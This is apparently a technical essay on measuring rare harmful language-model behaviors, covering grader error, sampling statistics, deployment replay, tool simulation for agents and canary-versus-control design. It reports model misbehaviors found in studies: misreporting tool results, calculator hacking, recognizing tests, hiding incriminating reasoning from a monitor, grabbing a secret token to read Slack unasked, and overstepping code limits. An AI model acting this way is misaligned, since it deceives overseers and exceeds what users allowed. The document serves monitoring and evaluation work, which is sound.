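With a perfect grader, detecting the same doubling takes 186,000 conversations per group, so the false flags multiply the requirement by nine. They also make it grow faster as the harm gets rarer. To detect a doubling from 5 to 10 per 100,000, a perfect grader needs 372,000 conversations per group, twice as many as before. The imperfect grader needs 6.6 million, four times as many as before, because halving the harm rate halves the difference between the groups but leaves the noise from false flags unchanged.

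The second, stricter grader described earlier cut the flagged rates to about 13 and 21 per 100,000. Using it reduces the requirement to about 320,000 conversations, which recovers most of the loss.

Grader errors may also cluster in particular kinds of conversation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides prompts and responses into categories and estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates separately in each, because a single pair of error rates mixes easy cases with hard ones. Suppose 90% of the false flags come from requests for fiction, which make up 10% of the traffic and contain 10% of the harm. If the team tested only the other 90% of the traffic, the service would need to collect about 420,000 conversations per group instead of 1.7 million. The team would then need a separate check on fiction, where a regression could otherwise go unseen.

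### When nothing turns up

A small canary often produces no cases of a severe harm. If the true rate is p, the chance that n conversations contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np = 3. So after n conversations without a case, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 100,000 clean conversations, the harm rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, which is 300 harmful responses a day on a service that produces 10 million. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the team needs 3 million clean conversations. With one harmful case in n conversations, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n.

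The rule applies only to a clean result, which a team can't count on getting. For example, 54,000 clean conversations would rule out a self-harm rate of 5.6 per 100,000, about 1.5 times GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7. But a model as safe as GPT-5.4 would have 54,000 clean conversations in a row only about 14% of the time.

The limit also applies only to what the grader can detect. If the grader catches 90% of harmful responses, the upper limit is 3.3/n, and if it catches 20%, the limit is 15/n.

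### The rate at which an unforeseen behavior should show up

All of this assumes that the team knows which behavior to count. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new, unlisted behavior would have to be before an audit of their sample should find it. They call this the detectable-incidence threshold, and they registered the calculation before looking at the GPT-5.4 production data.

1. The audit covers about 700,000 conversations from ChatGPT traffic after GPT-5.4's release.
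2. The team assumes that the audit will find any new type of misbehavior that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
3. It assumes that there are at most 10 new types, and it accepts a 5% chance of missing any of them. Dividing the 5% among the 10 types leaves a 0.5% chance of missing each one.
4. A type that the sample should contain 20 times on average will occur fewer than 10 times with a probability of 0.5%.
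5. The threshold is therefore 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type. If the assumptions hold, no new misbehavior occurred at 2.9 per 100,000 or more.

The choice of 10 as the limit on new types barely affects the threshold. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected behavior patterns from language models. They note that such behaviors often appear only after widespread use. Even if GPT-5.4 had 1,300 new types, the threshold would rise only to about 3.9 per 100,000.

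The assumption in step 2, perfect recall, matters much more. An auditor that reads 700,000 conversations has to notice that ten of them share something odd, without being told what to look for. If it recognizes only half of the occurrences and still needs ten to see a pattern, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it recognizes one in ten, the threshold rises to 29 per 100,000. For behaviors that seem harmless in any single conversation, such as mild flattery, the auditor might recognize none, in which case a larger sample wouldn't help.

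Williams and colleagues have tested recall on one case, the calculator hacking that their audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release. They call this limited evidence based on one fairly common behavior. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a recall as low as 5%.

A team can measure recall by planting known behaviors in the data and counting how many the audit finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to auditing whole models. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it when asked. If an audit found all 14 planted behaviors, the team could be 95% confident that the audit's recall was at least 81%, provided that the planted behaviors are as hard to spot as the real ones. To test this threshold, the team should plant each behavior about ten times in several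 hundred thousand ordinary conversations.

### Grading where the harm is likely

When a harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 conversations, random sampling is impractical for detecting anything but very large increases. Stratified sampling, used in the previous section to find cases that a grader misses, is one way around this. Williams and colleagues suggest it as a future extension of their method.

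If a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, detecting a doubling of that rate requires 1.9 million graded conversations per group. If a lightweight classifier can pick out the 0.5% of traffic that contains 90% of the harm, the rate within that slice is 180 per 100,000, and about 10,300 graded conversations per group are enough.

This reduces grading but not the size of the canary, because the new model still has to serve about 2.1 million user requests to collect 10,300 risky conversations. The saving is much larger in replay, where the team can take that many risky conversations from old logs.

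The team still needs to sample the other 99.5% of the traffic, because a new model can fail in places where the old one did not. The estimate from that sample is very imprecise. If the team grades 10,000 of these conversations and finds one harmful response, that case adds about 10 per 100,000 to the estimate, ten times the true rate. If it finds none, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 30 per 100,000.

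Importance sampling extends the same idea by giving each item its own probability of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) gives the ideal design, which is to sample only the defective cases. That requires already knowing which cases are defective, so practical methods approximate it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns the approximation in rounds. It runs a small sample, shifts the next sample toward the kinds of input that failed, repeats, and reweights the results at the end. This works when failures are systematic, but if a model fails at random on any input, no kind of input is worth sampling more heavily.

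### Making a rare output common

A model can also answer the same prompt safely almost every time and harmfully in a few cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

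Generating ten thousand answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues built a deliberately unsafe copy of each model. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the activations as the model wrote. The unsafe copy often produces harmful answers. They weighted each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe copy.

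Suppose the unsafe copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the real model. In 500 samples from the unsafe copy, about 100 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

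If the unsafe copy differs too much from the real model, a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by having the unsafe copy write only the opening words before the real model takes over. They chose the settings using a tenth of the questions. With 1,000 samples per question, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

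They could check this agreement only where the ordinary samples contained at least one harmful answer, which means rates of about 1 in 10,000 or higher. The method also produces much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one question to Phi-4, which the experiment doesn't confirm. A standard check is the effective sample size, which Dobi and colleagues also use at Pinterest. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one harmful answer has a weight of 0.05 and nine others have weights of 0.0001, the effective sample size is about 1, and the estimate is no better than one based on a single observation.

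An estimate from a single prompt is a poor guide to real use, because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the worst rewording it was 28%. Users will word the same question in different ways, so the team has to average over many realistic prompts.

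This method requires access to model weights, which developers have. The published tests used small models that answered a single message without first writing out their reasoning, and the prompts were either harmful or leading. The method has not been tested on the ordinary conversations that make up most of a canary. Any errors made by the model that judges the answers also affect the results.

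### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures in a large deployment from a test hundreds of times smaller. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behavior when it answers that prompt. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and in their data the highest probability grows predictably with the number of prompts.

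Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts became ten times rarer. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line through the ten highest values on a transformed scale. This approach is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

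They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model. The method did so 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

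Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because the model can compute that directly without generating answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing such an answer would exceed 50%.

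The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. But people trying to misuse a model adjust their requests to what works, and a more capable model attracts new uses. The line also depends on just ten prompts, and the largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was three orders of magnitude. Each of these problems could make a forecast for a billion conversations badly wrong.

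Errors of this size seriously limit comparisons between two models. If the new model's forecast is five times the old model's, the difference is well within the method's usual error. But a jump from one in a billion to one in a thousand is worth investigating, even if no test conversation has failed.

### Estimating probabilities far below one in 100,000

A separate line of research tries to estimate very small probabilities directly. It began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which estimated how often a small model would choose one particular next word on random inputs. Searching for inputs that trigger the word and reweighting them worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both worked better than random sampling.

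Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested such methods on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest words, the search often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The strongest activation-based method avoided this but tended to overestimate. Their own method was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates were penalized equally, but the activation-based method often did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Because a canary compares two models, the bias also has to be similar for both. An estimator that is ten times too high for each model still gives the right ratio, but one that returns zero for either model gives no usable ratio.

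Parulekar and Liu's method reaches rare events in stages. A thousand samples drawn directly would almost certainly miss an event with a probability of one in a million. But if samples can be graded by severity, the sampler can keep the most severe tenth, generate new samples near them, keep the most severe tenth of those, and so on. After six rounds, each keeping one in ten, it reaches events with a probability of one in a million.

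Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the same staged approach to complete answers without needing access to the model's internals. They measured how long answers were and how severely they repeated themselves in 10 open models, and length alone in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An estimate took as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were sequences of words that a formula picked from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The staged approach also needs a harm that can be scored by degree, as length can. A grader that only answers yes or no gives the sampler no intermediate scores to move through.

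Some tools find rare behaviors without estimating how common they are. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each next word before and after a round of training, and exaggerates the difference when generating text, so that whatever the training changed shows up more often. A release team could apply this to the old and new models, if the two share a vocabulary, and add anything alarming to its list of tracked behaviors. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on research at the AI lab Transluce, describes how researchers calculate a lower limit on the probability of a behavior, using a second model that produces the behavior more readily. This limit can show that a harm is common enough to stop a release. If the limit is low, the true rate could still be high, because the second model may have missed the answers in which the harm usually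 appears.

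## Replaying past conversations through the new model before release

A canary may need hundreds of thousands of conversations to detect a modest rise in a rare harm, and users receive harmful answers during the test. Replaying past conversations through the new model provides some of the evidence before release, without showing users the answers. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation.

### How a replay works

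Suppose a user asks for a list of trains to Boston, gets an answer, and then asks which train arrives before noon. The log holds two user messages and two answers from the old model.

1. Sample. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Cut. It keeps everything up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest. If the draw picks the second question, the new model sees the first question, the old model's answer to it and the second question. This retained part is called the prefix.
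3. Generate. The new model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those it will have after release.
4. Audit. An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that are not on the team's list, and the team adds any that matter.
5. Estimate. The team fixes a grader for each behavior and runs it on the new answers. If it flags 25 answers in 100,000, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
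6. Check. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic. It looks for behaviors the list missed, and compares each forecast with the actual rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its replay software too much. OpenAI forecast harassment at 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lower figure can't be read as an improvement because the method changed.

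### OpenAI's test on four GPT-5-series models

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They analyzed about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three models and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, Temporary Chats, traffic from developers' own applications, and conversations with attached files.

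Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. The first is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The second uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", past requests that had led models to misbehave, which cover nine categories of disallowed content. If the new model fails more of these prompts than the old one, the forecast is that misbehavior will rise. To forecast an actual rate, they fitted a line for each category through the test scores and real rates of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this is a fairly weak baseline.

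The GPT-5.4 study was preregistered, meaning its forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests were filed in a public registry before the outcomes were examined. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Forecasting the direction of a change

Across the nine disallowed-content categories and three updates, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Replay's one miss was sexual content under GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

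Part of the gap comes from the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so they forecast "no change" three times, and each counts as a miss. Without extremism, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. Replay's ability to forecast changes in extremism is an advantage, but it rests on rates of one or two per 100,000. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

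Before release, a team can't tell which categories will change, because it has only the forecast. In the published figures, replay forecast a change by a factor of 1.5 or more in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those, and in 7 of the 10 it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the real change will often be smaller.

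### Forecasting the rate itself

Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three updates), the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, since some categories are far more common than others. Fabricated facts, for example, were more than 50 times as common as unsafe self-harm answers under GPT-5.2 and nearly 90 times as common under GPT-5.4. The typical error of 1.5 times, mentioned earlier, is a median, and OpenAI adds that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The GPT-5.4 forecasts include some of the best and worst:

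| Category | GPT-5.2, actual per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results three times as often as GPT-5.2. A team that assumed no change would have missed the increase. Replay also forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

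To compare forecasting methods, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. For example, a forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 implies about 12 cases of calculator hacking in 700,000 responses. There were nearly 250, so that forecast scores very badly. Replay scored better than assuming the same rate as the last model in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was worse. Without the fabricated facts category, replay would have had the better average.

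The significance test flips signs because, if neither method is better, each category's difference in scores is equally likely to favor either one. It goes through every combination of signs for the 20 differences, about a million in all, and finds the share whose average favors replay at least as much as the real one. That share was 66% (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that replay beats the old rate overall. Replay did better where behavior changed, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9.

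### What changed after the preregistration

The published result is the third version of the analysis. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. An error in their code had made the challenging-prompts forecasts too weak. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the "same rate" forecast look much worse than it was.

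| Version | Replay against "same rate as the last model" | Replay against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, errors corrected | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

OpenAI's pre-release forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The final version does beat the challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues state that this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections went against their own method, which is a reason to trust the report, and the registry lets readers follow what happened. A release team can do the same with little effort by saving its forecasts and graders, with a date, before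 the canary begins.

### Why the replay environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The replay environment may differ from the real service, or people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Any gap between that extra replay and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. Any gap between the two replays comes from the conversations, because the model and the environment are the same. The two errors multiply:

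actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / replay on old conversations)

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay on new conversations gives 12, and the actual rate is 24. The actual rate is then 2.4 times the forecast. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2. If the replay had given 5, the change in conversations would have halved the rate and the environment would have raised it by a factor of 4.8, so the two effects would have partly canceled.

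With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. Tools are another likely source of error for this category, since a model can only misuse a browser in replay if the browser works there as it does in the real service.

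This is fairly encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software but can't know what users will ask next month. Sampling only the latest traffic may also reduce the error from changing conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from long windows and later concluded that recent data might have been better, because behavior rates drift from week to week even when the model stays the same.

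Another remedy is to replay the conversations through both models and compare the results. For harassment, replay gave rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a forecast of almost no change. The real rate rose slightly, from 56.0 to 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's real rate would have wrongly suggested a large improvement, because replay undercounted harassment for both models. Comparing the two replays mostly canceled this bias.

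OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through both models. The only statistically significant changes in disallowed content were a 40% rise in sexual content and a 40% fall in bad mental health answers. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. At that threshold, ten unchanged categories would produce one false alarm on average. When OpenAI compared its replay of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's real traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

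The environment also has to be realistic enough that the model doesn't treat it as a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of the samples from each group of conventional tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

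### Simulated tools for agents

Replay is much harder for an agent, which may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The files and services have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the team wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes what the tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

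- the original run, so that an identical command can get an identical result, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, a judge model saw a real run and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulator fooled it 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and a different judge might notice things that it missed. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks gave some stronger evidence of realism, since the misbehavior rates were close to those in its real traffic.

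OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports using the method on a stronger model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when, without asking, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at 3. If the models were equally likely to misbehave this badly, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

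The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. First, Astra may have recognized some replays as tests. Its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. After OpenAI removed the tasks where either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Second, the monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the drop could be misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects. In simulated office work, where OpenAI counted harmful outcomes, Astra caused them in 3.4% of tasks and Sol in 18.8%, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

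### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see a developer's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024, from people who got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

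In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The WildChat conversations also elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the behavior did not exist when users wrote the prompts. But in the six categories most connected to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was done, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had one or two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

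Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge every answer. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so this does not rule out favoritism. Outsiders can use WildChat to find a tenfold difference in ordinary chat, but it is too coarse to detect the changes that usually separate one release from the next.

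### What the canary team can take from a replay

A forecast rate helps set the sample size for the test. For hate content, replay forecast a rise from 17.8 to 25.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. Detecting that rise would take about 500,000 conversations in each group, by the formula in the previous section. The real rise was larger, and 78,000 conversations in each group would have been enough. For calculator hacking, replay forecast a fall, and a team that trusted the forecast might have stopped counting cases. Using forecasts to add categories or enlarge the canary is safer than using them to drop anything.

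After the canary starts, the team can also use the forecast to check its measurements. If the live rate is five times the forecast, then the model, the traffic or the replay differs from what the team believed, and the team should find out which. To decide whether the model got worse, the team should still rely on the comparison with the control group, which runs in the real environment.

The audit can find new behaviors to add to the list. Before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks and grouped the flagged runs by what the user had wanted and what the model did wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on what code it could change, and to start acting when the user had only asked a question. A team can write a grader for each of these behaviors and count how often it occurs in the canary. The audit will likely miss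 any new behavior rarer than the detectable-incidence threshold from the previous section.

Replay also allows paired comparisons, since both models can answer the same prompts. Suppose a grader flags 40 of the old model's answers and 60 of the new model's on 100,000 shared prompts. If these were separate samples, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of √(40 + 60) = 10, putting it two standard errors from zero. But if 30 of the prompts led to a flag for both models, McNemar's test excludes them because they don't help determine which model is worse. That leaves 10 prompts where only the old model was flagged and 30 where only the new one was. The difference is still 20, but the standard error falls to √(10 + 30) ≈ 6.3, so the result is more than three standard errors from zero. Pairing helps most when certain prompts provoke bad answers from any model, or when the grader raises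 false flags on certain topics regardless of which model answers. A canary loses this pairing because each user message goes to only one of the models.

### What replay cannot show

Replay usually generates only one answer. The earlier answers in the conversation come from the old model, and no user reacts to the new one, so replay can't show a model gradually drawing people into longer or more dependent conversations. Replay forecast 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 32.1. The environment may explain much of that gap, but a single answer would also tend to understate this kind of behavior. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The limit matters less for agents, because one turn can contain an entire task.

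Old conversations also can't contain requests that people make only once a model can handle them, so replaying more old traffic won't reveal harms that depend on such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new set of tools. Replay can also miss regressions because of the data it excludes. OpenAI's study left out every business account and every conversation with a file, so it could have missed a regression in reading spreadsheets.

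Finally, a replay tests the model more than the service around it. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5's real rates of disallowed content to be lower than its forecasts because the replay left out other safeguards that block bad answers. If new serving code corrupts some answers and the replay runs on different software, the forecast will miss the fault, which will first appear when real users reach the new system.

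## Comparing the canary group with a control group

In a canary, unlike in replay, real users react to the new model's answers. But a behavior rate from the canary group means little on its own. If the new model produces 12 flagged outputs per 100,000 responses, the team needs to know what the old model's rate would have been for the same kinds of users in the same hours.

### Why the control has to run at the same time

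A control group running over the same days as the canary group helps separate the new model's effect from changes in what users ask. The simplest method is to switch everyone to the new model and compare this week's rate with last week's, but this mixes the two. Google warns about differences between weekends and working days, and a news event or a widely shared prompt can also change what people ask a chat model within a day. Suppose a craze for violent role-play raises flagged outputs from 14 to 20 per 100,000 whichever model answers. A before-and-after comparison would make the whole rise look like an effect of the new model. With a control group, both rates rise to 20 and the difference stays near zero.

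The measurements also have to cover the same window as the canary. In an example from Google, a team judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, and a good release looks bad because the figure includes errors from an unrelated event before the canary began. The same thing can happen when graders work through a backlog, so the team should sort responses by when the model wrote them, not when a grader read them.

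Comparing the canary group with a concurrent control can miss problems that affect both groups, which usually share networks, databases and other machinery. If a safety filter that serves both models breaks, harmful answers rise in both groups and the comparison doesn't reveal the problem. Google therefore recommends absolute limits alongside the comparison. For example, a team might stop the release if unsafe self-harm answers exceed 10 per 100,000 in either group.

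### Why Kayenta starts a fresh baseline

Kayenta is an open-source program that judges canaries automatically. Google and Netflix launched it on April 10, 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018), and it runs inside Spinnaker, a tool for deploying software. In the setup Kaul and Phillips describe, the team leaves the existing servers alone and starts two small sets of new ones, typically three running the new version (the canary) and three running the old version (the baseline). Kayenta compares the canary only with the baseline, not with the existing servers that handle most of the traffic.

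The baseline has to match the canary in start time, number of servers, and the type and amount of traffic. Davidovich and Chamley explain why in *Canary analysis*, drawing on experience at Google and the navigation company Waze. A server that has run for weeks has full caches and different memory use, and the system that distributes requests may treat it differently. A new server would look slow beside it even with identical code.

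If a model's harm rate rises as conversations get longer, a canary group made up of new conversations can make a worse model look as safe as the old one. Say the old model gives 2 harmful answers per 100,000 responses early in a conversation and 12 per 100,000 late in one. Late responses make up 30% of the control group's traffic, because many of its conversations began weeks ago, but only 5% of the canary group's, because all of its conversations are new. The control group's rate is then 5 per 100,000. In the canary group, a new model exactly as safe as the old one would have a rate of 2.5, and one twice as harmful at every stage would have a rate of 5, the same as the control group. To avoid this, the team can draw both groups at the same moment and count only conversations that start afterwards. It also has to run the canary long enough for some of those conversations to reach the late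 stage.

Davidovich and Chamley also recommend A-A tests, in which the "canary" is the same version as the control. They write that the analysis should always pass, but a test with a 5% false alarm rate should fail about one A-A test in twenty. If four in twenty fail, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, something is probably wrong with the assignment, the logging or the statistics. They also suggest testing a version known to be bad, to see whether the analysis catches it. A model developer can do this without exposing anyone to such a version, by mixing harmful responses into the canary group's graded sample and checking that the alarm goes off.

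### Assigning requests, conversations or users

The team assigns traffic to the two models at random, but it has to choose what each random draw covers.

| Each draw covers | What can carry over between the groups | Effect on the sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Earlier answers in the same conversation | None |
| One conversation | Stored memories and the user's habits | None |
| One user | Little, unless people share accounts or have several | Larger, because a user's conversations are alike |

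Assigning each request to a model at random mixes the models within a conversation. Google notes that the canary's response to one request can change the client's next request, which may go to the control. If the canary gets 1% of requests and writes the fifth answer in a conversation, there is a 96% chance that the old model wrote all four earlier answers. The test then has the same weakness as replay, because the new model almost never continues a conversation shaped by its own answers.

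Drawing by conversation fixes that, but some chat products save facts from one conversation and insert them into later ones. If the new model flatters a user's business plan and the product saves a note that the plan is brilliant, that note is part of the old model's input in the user's next control conversation. This carry-over increases with the canary's share of traffic. Among users with ten past conversations since the canary began, about 10% have had at least one with the new model when the canary is at 1% of traffic. When it is at 25%, about 94% have, and few control conversations are free of the new model's influence. Since both groups inherit the same memories, the difference between them will usually shrink.

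Randomizing by user keeps each person with one model, so it can show harms that build up over weeks, such as growing dependence on the assistant. It is the best default for a product with accounts and memory. However, it needs a larger sample and puts a heavier burden on the people in the canary group, who get the new model every time.

For agents, the unit of random assignment should be at least a whole task. Google advises teams with long processing jobs to run every step of a job on the same pool of servers, either canary or control, and to run the canary for at least as long as one job takes. A two-hour canary of a coding agent that counts only finished tasks leaves out tasks that take longer than two hours, in which the agent has the most time to do damage.

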